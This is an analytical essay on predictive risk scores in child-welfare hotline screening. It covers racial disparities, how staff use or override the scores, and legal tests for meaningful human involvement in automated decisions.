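- In 2024 Allegheny County DHS cited an earlier version of the Rittenhouse study, in which the gap among the highest-risk reports fell by 83 percent. The published figure is 65 percent.

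There is fair evidence that the tool narrowed the gap at the highest scores, but weaker evidence of a lasting effect across all reports.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. They disclose that the county contracted them to build the tool, that they still work with the county on other projects, and that they have interests in a data consulting company. Rittenhouse and colleagues added in a 2024 draft that nobody had commissioned the analysis. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but an independent team should repeat the work.

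### Two baselines

Staff and the score can both deserve credit. Suppose a hotline receives reports about 100 Black children and 100 white children.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| Score alone | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Staff with the score | 52 | 44 | 8 |

Without the score, staff overlook four white children whose families have long records that nobody has time to read. The score flags those four, but it also flags 16 Black children and four other white children whose current reports are minor but whose families have had a lot of contact with public agencies. Staff read those reports and close them.

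A researcher who compares the final decisions with the score alone sees the gap fall from 20 to 8 and credits the staff, as Cheng and colleagues did. One who compares them with the decisions of staff alone sees it fall from 12 to 8 and credits the score, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did. Both are right, but a county deciding whether to remove its screeners needs the comparison with the score alone, while one deciding whether to buy a tool needs the comparison with staff alone.

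The example also shows that staff and a score together can produce a smaller racial gap than either does alone, but only if each corrects the other in the right cases.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In Kentucky, combining judges' discretion with a risk score seems to have widened the racial gap in bail decisions. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined hearings where a judge sees a score and a recommendation, then either releases the defendant without payment or sets bail, which keeps the defendant in jail until they can pay. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the study, judges departed from the recommendation for certain types of defendant, and set bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was wider than it would have been under the recommendations alone, and wider than before judges had the score.

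Selective overrides can widen a racial gap even when the tool's recommendations are nearly equal. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 70 of 100 Black defendants and 75 of 100 white defendants. If judges detain 14 of those 70 Black defendants and five of those 75 white defendants, and otherwise follow the tool, they release 56 Black defendants and 70 white defendants. The gap in release rates grows from 5 percentage points to 14.

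Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier research agrees with Albright's result rather than theirs. They suspect that teamwork helped in Allegheny County, where colleagues discuss difficult reports, but they did not test this.

### What each arrangement can promise

If the machine alone decides, an agency can promise consistency and can calculate and publish the racial gap in advance. But the records may describe families unfairly, and no screener would be there to notice.

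A joint arrangement fixes the racial gap in advance only for the cases that the software settles. Suppose Allegheny County had let the first version close every report with a score below 10 and investigate every "mandatory" one. In the corrected data, the software would have settled similar shares of cases involving Black and white children (43 and 45 percent), but with different outcomes. It would have investigated 32.5 percent of the Black children and closed the reports on 10.3 percent, compared with 20.8 and 24.2 percent for white children. An agency that uses this arrangement should compare the shares investigated and closed for each race, as well as the total share settled by the software.

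When a person decides every case, they can correct for a misleading record, but the agency can't know in advance whether their corrections will narrow or widen the racial gap. To find out, it has to count overrides by race at each level of the score and check what happened to the children. Adding a default may help, as it seems to have done for Allegheny's highest scores, but it does so by removing some discretion.

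None of the three arrangements can change who gets reported. If neighbours, teachers and doctors call about Black families more readily than about white families in the same circumstances, a hotline that investigates the same share of calls about each group will still investigate too many Black families.

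## Why staff use the same score differently

The studies of race compare averages for a whole hotline, which can hide large differences between screeners. If one screener follows the score and another ignores it, a family's chance of an investigation depends on who answers the phone. Allegheny County adopted the tool partly to make decisions more uniform.

### Allegheny's first two years

The county paid a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to study how staff responded to the tool. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports the firm's two surveys of call screeners. In September 2016, about two months after the launch, 16 of the 21 screeners replied. Over 40 percent of them (about seven people) said they used the score consistently when making a recommendation, and 31 percent (five people) said they rarely used it, if at all.

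Another 18 replies came in February 2017, after the county had made technical improvements. The percentages in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) work out to two screeners who always used the score, five who almost always did and six who occasionally did. That leaves five who rarely or never used it, so the split had barely changed.

Three of the screeners who did not use the score said they had already formed their recommendation before running it, as might be expected when the county asks them to rate the family first. Another said they would pass the information to the supervisor to decide. The hotline worked that way until August 2016, with screeners gathering the facts and supervisors making the decision. The county then introduced the score and began asking screeners to recommend an outcome at the same time, so some of the variation may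 come from the new task.

Some of the differences between screeners are older than the tool. In interviews just before the launch, some screeners told the evaluators that they searched the county's database for nearly every report, while others said they did so less than half the time. The software now does much of that search for everyone, but each screener still decides how much weight to give the result.

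The county also commissioned Stanford University to study the tool's results. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported after. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action or somebody reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy rose among children whom staff screened in, though part of the gain faded. It may have fallen slightly among those whom staff screened out, mostly at ages four to six. The tool may not have caused that drop, because the county stopped requiring home visits for that age group at about the same time.

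To measure consistency, the researchers took the 11 screeners who had handled many reports in both periods and checked whether their results had become more alike. They found no significant change, either in accuracy or in the share of children screened in. (The county's summary describes this as consistency "within" each screener, which is a different matter. A screener can treat similar families the same way every time and still be far stricter than the person at the next desk.)

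Eleven screeners are too few to support a firm conclusion. In a simple comparison of the two periods, the spread between them would have to shrink by nearly half for the change to be statistically significant. The evaluation therefore rules out only a large improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who had more years of data, did find that screeners' racial gaps became more similar.

### Did screeners defer to the score?

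The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that screeners were starting to follow a score that was supposed to assist them. She reported that screeners had asked to change their own risk ratings after seeing the score. The consultants' survey offers a little support, because one respondent complained about being unable to adjust the ratings, which the software locked once the score appeared. But changing a rating in light of new information is not in itself deference, and a score that never changed anyone's mind would be useless.

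The county replied that staff were free to disagree and often did. The table below gives the figures the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published for the first version, from December 2016 to November 2018. The last column matters because investigators never saw the score.

| Score shown | Screened in | Of those, accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
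| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |

In February 2018, Eubanks (2018) answered in an open letter, quoting the journalist Dan Hurley, who had written in the *New York Times Magazine* that screeners and supervisors would now have less discretion to override the tool. Eubanks asked the county to publish any such plans. The concern was reasonable, since the second version, introduced later that year, required supervisors to justify in writing any decision to close a high-risk report. By 2019 the county was considering a "stronger approach" to get more agreement at both ends of the scale.

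The table shows that not every screener defers to the score, but it can't show how individual screeners behave. Suppose 30 percent of screeners always follow the score, while the other 70 percent ignore it and investigate 44 percent of reports whatever the score. Together they would investigate 61 percent of mandatory reports (30 + 0.7 × 44) and 31 percent of low-scoring ones (0.7 × 44). The figures could be the same if every screener gave the score the same moderate weight.

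A higher rate at higher scores also does not prove that the score influenced anybody. In the historical data, before screeners had a score, staff had investigated about three-quarters of the highest-risk group and 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases. That 27-point gap is close to the 30 points in the table, although the groups are not strictly comparable. Screeners were reading many of the same family records as the model, so they would have investigated high-scoring cases more often even without seeing the score.

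The last column suggests that staff often had good reasons for departing from the score. When staff investigated a low-scoring report, investigators accepted the family for services 35 percent of the time, not far below the 45 percent for mandatory reports. Screeners seem to have picked out the low-scoring families who needed help, so two screeners who treat the same score differently may have heard different things from their callers.

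### Oh's explanation

Oh thinks Eubanks and the county were each right about some of the staff. The county's figures do not rule out that a few screeners trust the score too much, and the first survey found both heavy users of the score and people who ignored it.

Oh blames the designers for never saying what screeners should do when the score conflicts with their judgement. Some screeners then revise their recommendation, while others keep it. Oh compares this with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges used sentencing scores selectively.

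To reach this conclusion, Oh first dismisses poor training as a cause, because all 18 screeners in the second survey agreed that they were "adequately prepared to use the tool". This is weak evidence, because people can feel prepared when they aren't, especially if nobody tells them how their cases turned out.

In the same survey, 17 of the 18 respondents (94 percent) said they understood how the score should inform screening decisions, which conflicts with Oh's claim that staff lacked this guidance. If their answers prove that the training was sound, they also prove that staff had the guidance. More likely, both answers measure confidence, and different screeners were confident about different rules.

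Other details in the consultants' report support Oh better:

- One member of staff expected the tool to help mainly with borderline reports. Hornby Zeller Associates had to add that the county wanted screeners to use it for every neglect report.
- Another warned that people kept forgetting that the score was not about the current allegations. The very next sentence of the consultants' report gets this wrong, listing the current allegation among the things the score takes into account.
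- When a score looked wrong, nine screeners told a supervisor and three went back to the records.

People who disagree about what a score covers, or which reports it is for, will use it differently.

Staff did have some guidance, including practice cases in training on when to look for more data and how to apply the results. Eubanks also quotes a supervisor who thought that a mismatch between a screener's research and the score usually meant the screener had missed something. Treating a mismatch this way is close to the fail-safe use that Oh thinks the existing design allows. But this seems to have been one supervisor's advice, and other supervisors may have advised differently.

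Few screeners seem to have followed such advice. In the second survey, just over 60 percent said they rarely or never searched the records again when the score was high. Most said they had already searched them. One said that the score "stands for" whatever the tool had pulled from the records. Telling screeners to search again would therefore have changed what most of them did, but they would have needed some idea of what to look for.

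### What the designers had already decided

The Allegheny tool's designers left staff to resolve conflicts, but they had already decided what would count as a conflict. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of the tool by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that design decisions that look technical, such as how to turn probabilities into scores, are policy choices about families.

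The score was designed to predict removal from home, but staff mostly think of risk as immediate danger. A screener who rates a family as low-risk and then sees a score of 18 may therefore think the two ratings conflict, although both could be correct.

Staff also used the same score differently because the tool grouped the probabilities into 20 equal bands. In Douglas County, Colorado, which has a similar tool, a score below 9 meant a chance of removal under 5 percent, while a score of 20 meant 35 percent. The eight lowest scores therefore cover less than five percentage points, and most of the variation in risk is near the top. A screener who assumes a 10 is half as risky as a 20 will see a conflict with their own judgement where there isn't one, or miss one that exists.

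For the highest scores, the county also set the software to default to an investigation unless a supervisor objected, so staff were not entirely without instructions. They still closed 39 percent of these mandatory reports, which suggests that missing guidance was not the main reason they used scores differently. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

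That judgement may be too harsh, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screen-in rate rose 13 points for reports that belonged in the mandatory group. But even after that rise, there was still a lot of disagreement, considering that the instruction was explicit.

The county's explanation is that many of these children are older, and the allegations about them "do not feel like abuse/neglect" to screening staff. A 16-year-old who has stopped going to school may score 19 because of a long family history. The county points out that hospital data show such children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. Staff can accept that and still doubt that a child-abuse investigation is the remedy. The county came close to agreeing when it suggested finding other services for these teenagers. The disagreement is about what an investigation is for, so an instruction about conflicts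 would not settle it.

### Experience and pressure at work

Experience also affects how staff use a score, so missing guidance is not the whole explanation. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova studied screening decisions at a child-abuse hotline and found that senior workers were far more likely to screen reports in, even after allowing for the score and other features of the case. Less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened reports before the tool arrived.

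New staff may trust the score more because they have less experience to weigh against it. They may also have learned the job from a system that already emphasised family history, so they would agree with the score even without looking at it. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and senior workers may handle reports that differ in ways the data don't record. In either case, staff turnover could raise agreement with the score without any change in the rules. A county that tracked only the agreement rate might mistake the loss of its most experienced screeners for an improvement.

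Managers also affect how staff use a score. In another study of the Allegheny hotline, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues reported that staff felt pressure not to depart from the tool too often. Someone who expects a manager to count overrides has more reason to follow a score they don't believe than a colleague who worries less about the count.

Time pressure had the opposite effect. In late 2017, turnover, medical leave and a rise in calls left the Allegheny hotline short of staff. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners stopped following the normal procedure and sorted reports into three piles before running the tool: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. Some reports in the last pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. Frontline managers had not told the department about the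 change, and the department admits it was lucky to notice. It then gave the staff extra help and began to monitor how long each report waited for a score.

Rewording the instructions would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody was looking at the scores in time. The episode also shows that the same people can use a score one month and skip it the next. Staffing at the hotline ranged from four screeners on weekend evenings to 15 on weekday afternoons, so milder versions of the problem may have been common.

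### Tight rules, loose rules and a say in the tool

Agencies can try to reduce these differences by setting rules for how staff use the score. *The Goldilocks Problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) compares child welfare agencies that used an actuarial risk assessment under different rules. Workers who had to follow the result closely found it hard to act on what they knew about a family, while the assessment had little influence on the decisions of workers who were free to depart from it.

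This supports Oh's view that the agency's rules matter, but it also means that a clear rule is not enough. "Always follow the score" and "use the score however you like" are both clear. Staff would probably be more uniform under the first, but they would be unable to use the knowledge that makes a human decision worth having.

For *From Satisficing to Artificing* (2021), Thea Snow interviewed frontline staff who used algorithmic tools in public services and asked whether they ignored the tool, deferred to it or combined it with their own judgement. Most combined the two, some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. Staff were more willing to use a tool that preserved their agency, for instance by letting them adjust it.

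Allegheny County's experience supports this. Screeners there asked for the current allegations to be included in the second version of the tool, and the county agreed because this increased the screeners' confidence in the score. But staff may trust a tool more without making better decisions, and including the allegations also made double counting more likely.

Staff also tend to give moderate answers in interviews, since few professionals will tell a researcher that they do whatever the computer recommends. Recordings of staff at work are better evidence of how they use the score.

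### What teams did with the score in Douglas County

Martin Eiermann, Wildeman and two co-authors obtained such recordings from Douglas County, which filmed 52 screening meetings soon after it introduced its tool. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports, which the teams discussed for an average of about 12 minutes each. The teams saw a score for only some of these reports, because the county was running a randomised trial.

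Staff had three hours of training. They learned that the score was based on past records, not the current report, and that it did not require any particular action. The county told them to discuss the report first, then open the score and factor it into the final decision. They therefore knew when to look at the score but not how much weight to give it, which is the gap Oh describes.

The teams welcomed scores that matched their own view and never questioned them. They disregarded middling scores. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, so the teams could have agreed on a level of risk that called for an investigation, but nobody in the transcripts did.

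Some of the reasons workers gave for dismissing a conflicting score were sensible. In four cases, a team closed a report because the family was already in touch with a social worker or a drug counsellor. Other reasons were mistaken because workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but this model did not use criminal records. One worker said a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, which the model did not count.

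A high score changed the outcome in only two cases, where it worked as a fail-safe although nobody had designed it as one. In one, the team had decided to close an allegation of physical abuse that had little evidence, but after seeing a score of 16 they looked again at some unexplained cuts. In the other, the team had meant to close an allegation of sexual abuse concerning a child who already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation of both.

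The score changed just two decisions across 207 reports, but it was visible for only some of those reports, and it can change a decision only when it conflicts with the team's view. The researchers also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but their test was imprecise. Within its margin of error, the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about a seventh to three times the odds at a score of 1. The transcripts are much better evidence of how teams reason than of how often the score matters.

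These teams also complicate Oh's theory. They had the same gap in their instructions as Allegheny's screeners but developed a fairly uniform habit of keeping to the first decision, so missing guidance doesn't necessarily divide staff into followers and sceptics. Meetings may have smoothed out individual differences, because the teams had to agree. The researchers could not follow individuals from one meeting to the next, so they can't say whether some workers regularly argued for the score and lost.

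### A county where the supervisor mattered more than the score

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county with similar meetings and similarly open instructions. Facilitators there were told that the score was an additional piece of information and that teams should otherwise deliberate as before. The tool's effects were small, and the January 2026 draft of the paper is inconsistent about their direction. According to the abstract, the tool lowered screen-in rates for low-risk reports, but a sentence in the findings attributes the overall effect to higher rates for very-low-risk and low-risk reports.

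The regression tables support the abstract. Each figure below is the sum of the relevant coefficients from the regressions with the most controls. The first column compares reports by whether the team used the score, and the second by whether the score was available.

| Predicted risk | Change when team used score | Change when score was available |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 points | −3.7 points |
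| Low | −9.1 points | −4.0 points |
| Medium | −8.6 points | −2.2 points |
| High | −4.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Very high | −1.7 points | +1.6 points |

Both columns show a fall for low-risk reports, though the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The columns differ for high-risk reports. The second suggests that teams investigated more of these when a score was available, which the draft overlooks when it concludes that high-risk reports were unaffected. Comparing reports by whether a score was available is fairer than comparing them by whether it was opened, because facilitators chose when to open the score and may have done so for unusual cases.

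In the same tables, the family's predicted risk category and whether the team had used the score together accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in screening decisions. Adding which of about 40 supervisors led the meeting raised this to about 7 percent, so the supervisor's identity added more than the other two factors combined. Supervisors did not get their cases at random, so some of this increase reflects the reports they handled. It still suggests that the differences between staff that the score was meant to reduce remained after it was introduced.

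Haim and Vaithianathan also state that the effects faded after the early months, and they suggest that staff had either absorbed the tool's lessons or learned to disregard it. But the draft gives no month-by-month estimates, and use of the tool seemed to rise over time. The study's design also can't distinguish the two explanations. The same pool of workers staffed the morning teams, which could see scores, and the afternoon teams, which could not. If people applied in the afternoon what they had learned from the scores in the morning, the difference between the sessions would shrink even though the tool still had an effect.

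The researchers conclude that agencies face a dilemma, because a score may have very little effect if staff can use it as they please, but changing decisions may require a rule about how to use it. They suggest that teams investigate high-scoring reports by default and give reasons when they don't. Allegheny has a default of this kind for high scores, which its staff overrode in more than a third of cases.

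### Testing the instructions

None of these hotline studies varied only the instructions. The Allegheny evaluations compare periods in which the county changed the score, the screeners' duties and the rules on home visits at the same time. The Colorado trials varied whether teams could see a score, and Bosk and Feely compared agencies that could differ in many other ways.

The closest evidence concerns labels and recommendations. In the county with morning and afternoon teams, the screen also placed each score in a coloured risk category. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just on either side of each boundary, which had almost the same predicted risk but different labels. When the label changed from orange to red, teams investigated more often and chose the more formal kind of investigation more often. When it changed from "very low" to "low", they investigated less often, and most of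 the other boundaries made no difference. The unexpected drop at the "low" boundary, as one result among several tests, is a reason to be cautious about the others. At most, the findings suggest that a colour can slightly influence what staff decide, even if the agency didn't intend it to.

Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) gives stronger evidence from bail hearings. Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations led to more lenient decisions. Recommendations can therefore affect decisions independently of the information in the score. But a recommendation proposes an outcome, whereas Oh wants designers to tell staff how to resolve a disagreement.

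A county could test that by changing only the screeners' instructions and keeping the score, display and workload the same. Screeners would first get the usual advice to treat the score as additional information. Later they would get a specific rule for cases where their own rating and the score were far apart. They would reopen the file, check a short list of likely causes (an unread earlier report, a relative who has left the household, an allegation the model can't use), write down which one explained the difference, and then keep or change their recommendation.

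Screeners can't forget a rule once they have learned it, so they could not switch back and forth. The county could instead give each screener a random date to start using the new rule. At any moment some would be using it and others would not, and a busy month or a change in the law would affect both groups.

The main measurement would be how often each screener departs from their first rating when the score conflicts with it. Allegheny already records that rating before the score appears. If the rule works as Oh expects, these rates should become more similar across screeners. The county should use the screener's own recommendation rather than the final decision, which a supervisor may have changed.

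Allegheny would be just about large enough for the trial. It had 11,751 general protective services reports in 2017 and 23 screener positions in 2019. If nine in ten reports have a score and a quarter of those scores conflict with the screener's rating, each screener would face about 115 conflicts a year, or roughly 57 under each set of instructions. Suppose screeners now change their minds in 30 percent of conflicts on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across screeners. If the new rule halved that standard deviation, the trial would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the change. A trial across several counties could detect a smaller change.

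A cheaper version would give every screener the same 40 old reports, with scores, and assign the two sets of instructions at random. Differences between screeners then could not come from the calls they happened to receive. But nothing would be at stake, and the screeners could not question the caller.

Either version should also test whether decisions improve, because screeners who all ignore the score would be consistent too. In the cheaper version, the county could include reports whose scores researchers had altered, and count how often staff noticed under each set of instructions. In the full trial, the county would need to track the children's later injuries, which would take many more reports than measuring consistency.

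## What the law counts as a human decision, and who answers for it

Allegheny County answers critics of its tool by saying that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". On this view, a person makes a decision if they had the power to decide differently, even if they nearly always follow the software's recommendation. Lawmakers and judges elsewhere have had to decide whether having that power is enough, because many rules on automated decisions apply only when no human really decided. European, British and Californian rules don't bind a county in Pennsylvania, but their tests are useful for judging what its staff do.

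### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents.

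The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, gave it a poor report on her. When she asked for the data behind the report, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions, a defence much like Allegheny County's.

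The CJEU rejected that argument. It held that a "decision" can include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA had calculated this one automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends.

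The judges worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank might then have to give OQ an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would not have to give it to anyone.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog notes that whether a score could be a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions were met. It adds that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The same score could therefore count as a decision when one client uses it but only as information when another does.

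### Applying the test to a hotline

If a European agency used the first Allegheny tool as Allegheny's staff did, the score would probably not count as a decision. Staff investigated only 61 percent of the reports labelled "mandatory", far fewer than "almost all cases".

A higher rate of agreement would not settle the matter either. Suppose staff investigated 95 of every 100 families in the top risk group. In Allegheny's historical data, they had investigated 75 of every 100 in that group before any score existed, so the score might have changed the outcome for only about 20. The judgment sets no percentage and gives no method for telling whether the score influenced staff or they simply agreed with it.

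If the score did play a determining role, the agency would need a law authorising its use, because it has no contract with the family and can hardly ask parents under suspicion for their consent. The GDPR's introductory text also says that automated decisions "should not concern a child". Courts are guided by that text but not bound by it, though an agency that automated decisions about children would still have to explain why it should not apply.

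### Real involvement in British and Californian rules

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes predicting a person's behaviour from their data.

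The Act permits most automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. It is stricter about sensitive data, such as health records. A hotline model that used addiction treatment records, as Allegheny's first version did, could make fully automated decisions only with explicit consent, or on grounds of substantial public interest backed by a law or a contract.

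The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Allegheny's high-risk default would easily pass as a human decision under this test, because a supervisor can always object. Under the general test, whether it passed would depend on what the supervisor did with that opportunity.

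The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out the general test for human involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. The test applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as involvement either.

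When software closes the lowest-scoring reports in a joint arrangement, those closures would be automated decisions even if staff read all the other reports and checked a sample of the closed ones. The early trial in Northampton County is less clear. Supervisors there could approve closing a low-scoring report without reading it, which is not meaningful involvement. But a screener who had not seen the score had already read the report and chosen to close it, so a person had made the decision before the supervisor approved it.

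Another ICO page, *What is ADM?* (2026), gives an example similar to hotline screening. A hospital uses software to predict how urgent each patient's case is and sort patients accordingly. If nobody is meaningfully involved in the sorting, it is an automated decision, even though a doctor will treat the patient later. By the same reasoning, a hotline's screening decision would not count as human just because someone investigates the case later.

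Organisations often misjudge whether their decisions count as human. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

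California has a more compact definition. Under the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), human involvement requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

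Some Allegheny staff might have failed the first part, since a colleague complained that people kept forgetting that the score left out the current allegations.

The first draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The agency narrowed the definition to simplify compliance and focus on the riskier uses, those without human involvement, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. A business can therefore avoid the rules by adding a qualified reviewer, however strongly the score influences that person. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. Government bodies are exempt, so the rules would not cover a county hotline in California.

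### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) applies to high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

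This puts much of the responsibility on designers, whereas the other rules mainly concern what the reviewer did. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not name child-protection screening, so a European hotline might not be covered. The duties also have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

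### What a judge may do with a score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use a COMPAS score to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and that they had to receive a list of concerns about the tool along with the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless".

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls this reasoning contradictory. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in using one that isn't allowed to change any.

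That criticism of the grounds for upholding the sentence is fair, but the rule that a score may not determine a sentence can be defended. A judge who is undecided between prison and supervised treatment might choose treatment partly because the score is low. The score then changes the sentence without determining it, because it would not have been enough without the other reasons. It is harder to check whether a judge has followed the rule. The CJEU relied on a finding about what lenders usually did, whereas the Wisconsin court relied on what one judge would have done without the score, which even that judge may not know.

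### Green's case against oversight rules

Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted only "solely" automated decisions, a restriction an agency can avoid by having somebody sign off on each decision. Fourteen, including all ten documents on the Allegheny tool and on risk scores in criminal justice, relied on staff being free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

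Green first objects that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Agencies adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Studies have found that people usually depart from a model's advice in the wrong cases, as did most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied. Studies have also found that explanations can make people trust bad advice.

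How often a reviewer disagrees with an algorithm is a poor measure of oversight, though some regulators have treated constant agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 95 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer would override it five times. A careless reviewer who overrode 20 answers at random would look more independent but would, on average, correct one mistake and introduce 19.

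The second objection is that oversight rules help agencies defend flawed tools. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When critics raised concerns, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Allegheny County argued that its tool would have few unintended harms because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

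Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. One model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The best reply is that hotline staff have done better than Green's evidence would suggest. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners caught many of the tool's errors. The later Colorado trial found fair evidence that teams with a score reduced harm to children, and no sign that the score alone would have done better. Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. For example, a parent who can talk to someone able to change the decision can explain that a violent relative moved out last year.

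Green's complaint about definitions is also partly out of date, because California now has a three-part test and the UK regulator has drafted criteria. But those definitions cover what reviewers know, do and have the authority to change, so a screener could meet all of them and still make worse decisions than relying on the score alone would produce.

The reply therefore justifies human oversight at hotlines that have tested it, but not a general rule that any tool is acceptable once a qualified person reviews its output. Trials like Colorado's are close to what Green wants agencies to run before they adopt a tool. The reply also does not answer the second objection, because even good oversight does not show that an agency should be scoring families at all.

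### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. She compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the system and its makers.

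One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the system that handed them control in those conditions.

Green describes a similar pattern after police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The software companies blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors had chosen to give them the system.

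A hotline supervisor could end up in the same position. If a supervisor closes a report under Allegheny's high-risk protocol and a parent later injures the child, the file will contain the supervisor's written reasons but none from whoever set the threshold or decided to hide the numerical score.

### When a recommendation protects the person who follows it

A tool can also reduce the blame that falls on the person using it. In the bail hearings that Albright studied, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may make a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

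The rule for setting a threshold shows how this could work. Suppose a judge considers the criticism for a release that goes wrong four times as bad as setting bail needlessly. The judge then sets bail when the risk is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If a recommendation to release halves the expected criticism, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. The judge would now release a defendant with a 25 percent risk without having learned anything new about them.

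The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges might also treat a recommendation as good advice about how much risk to accept. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* gives some further support, reporting that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Judges would behave this way if they followed recommendations more closely when they could lose their job over a mistake, though they may simply have wanted to look tough.

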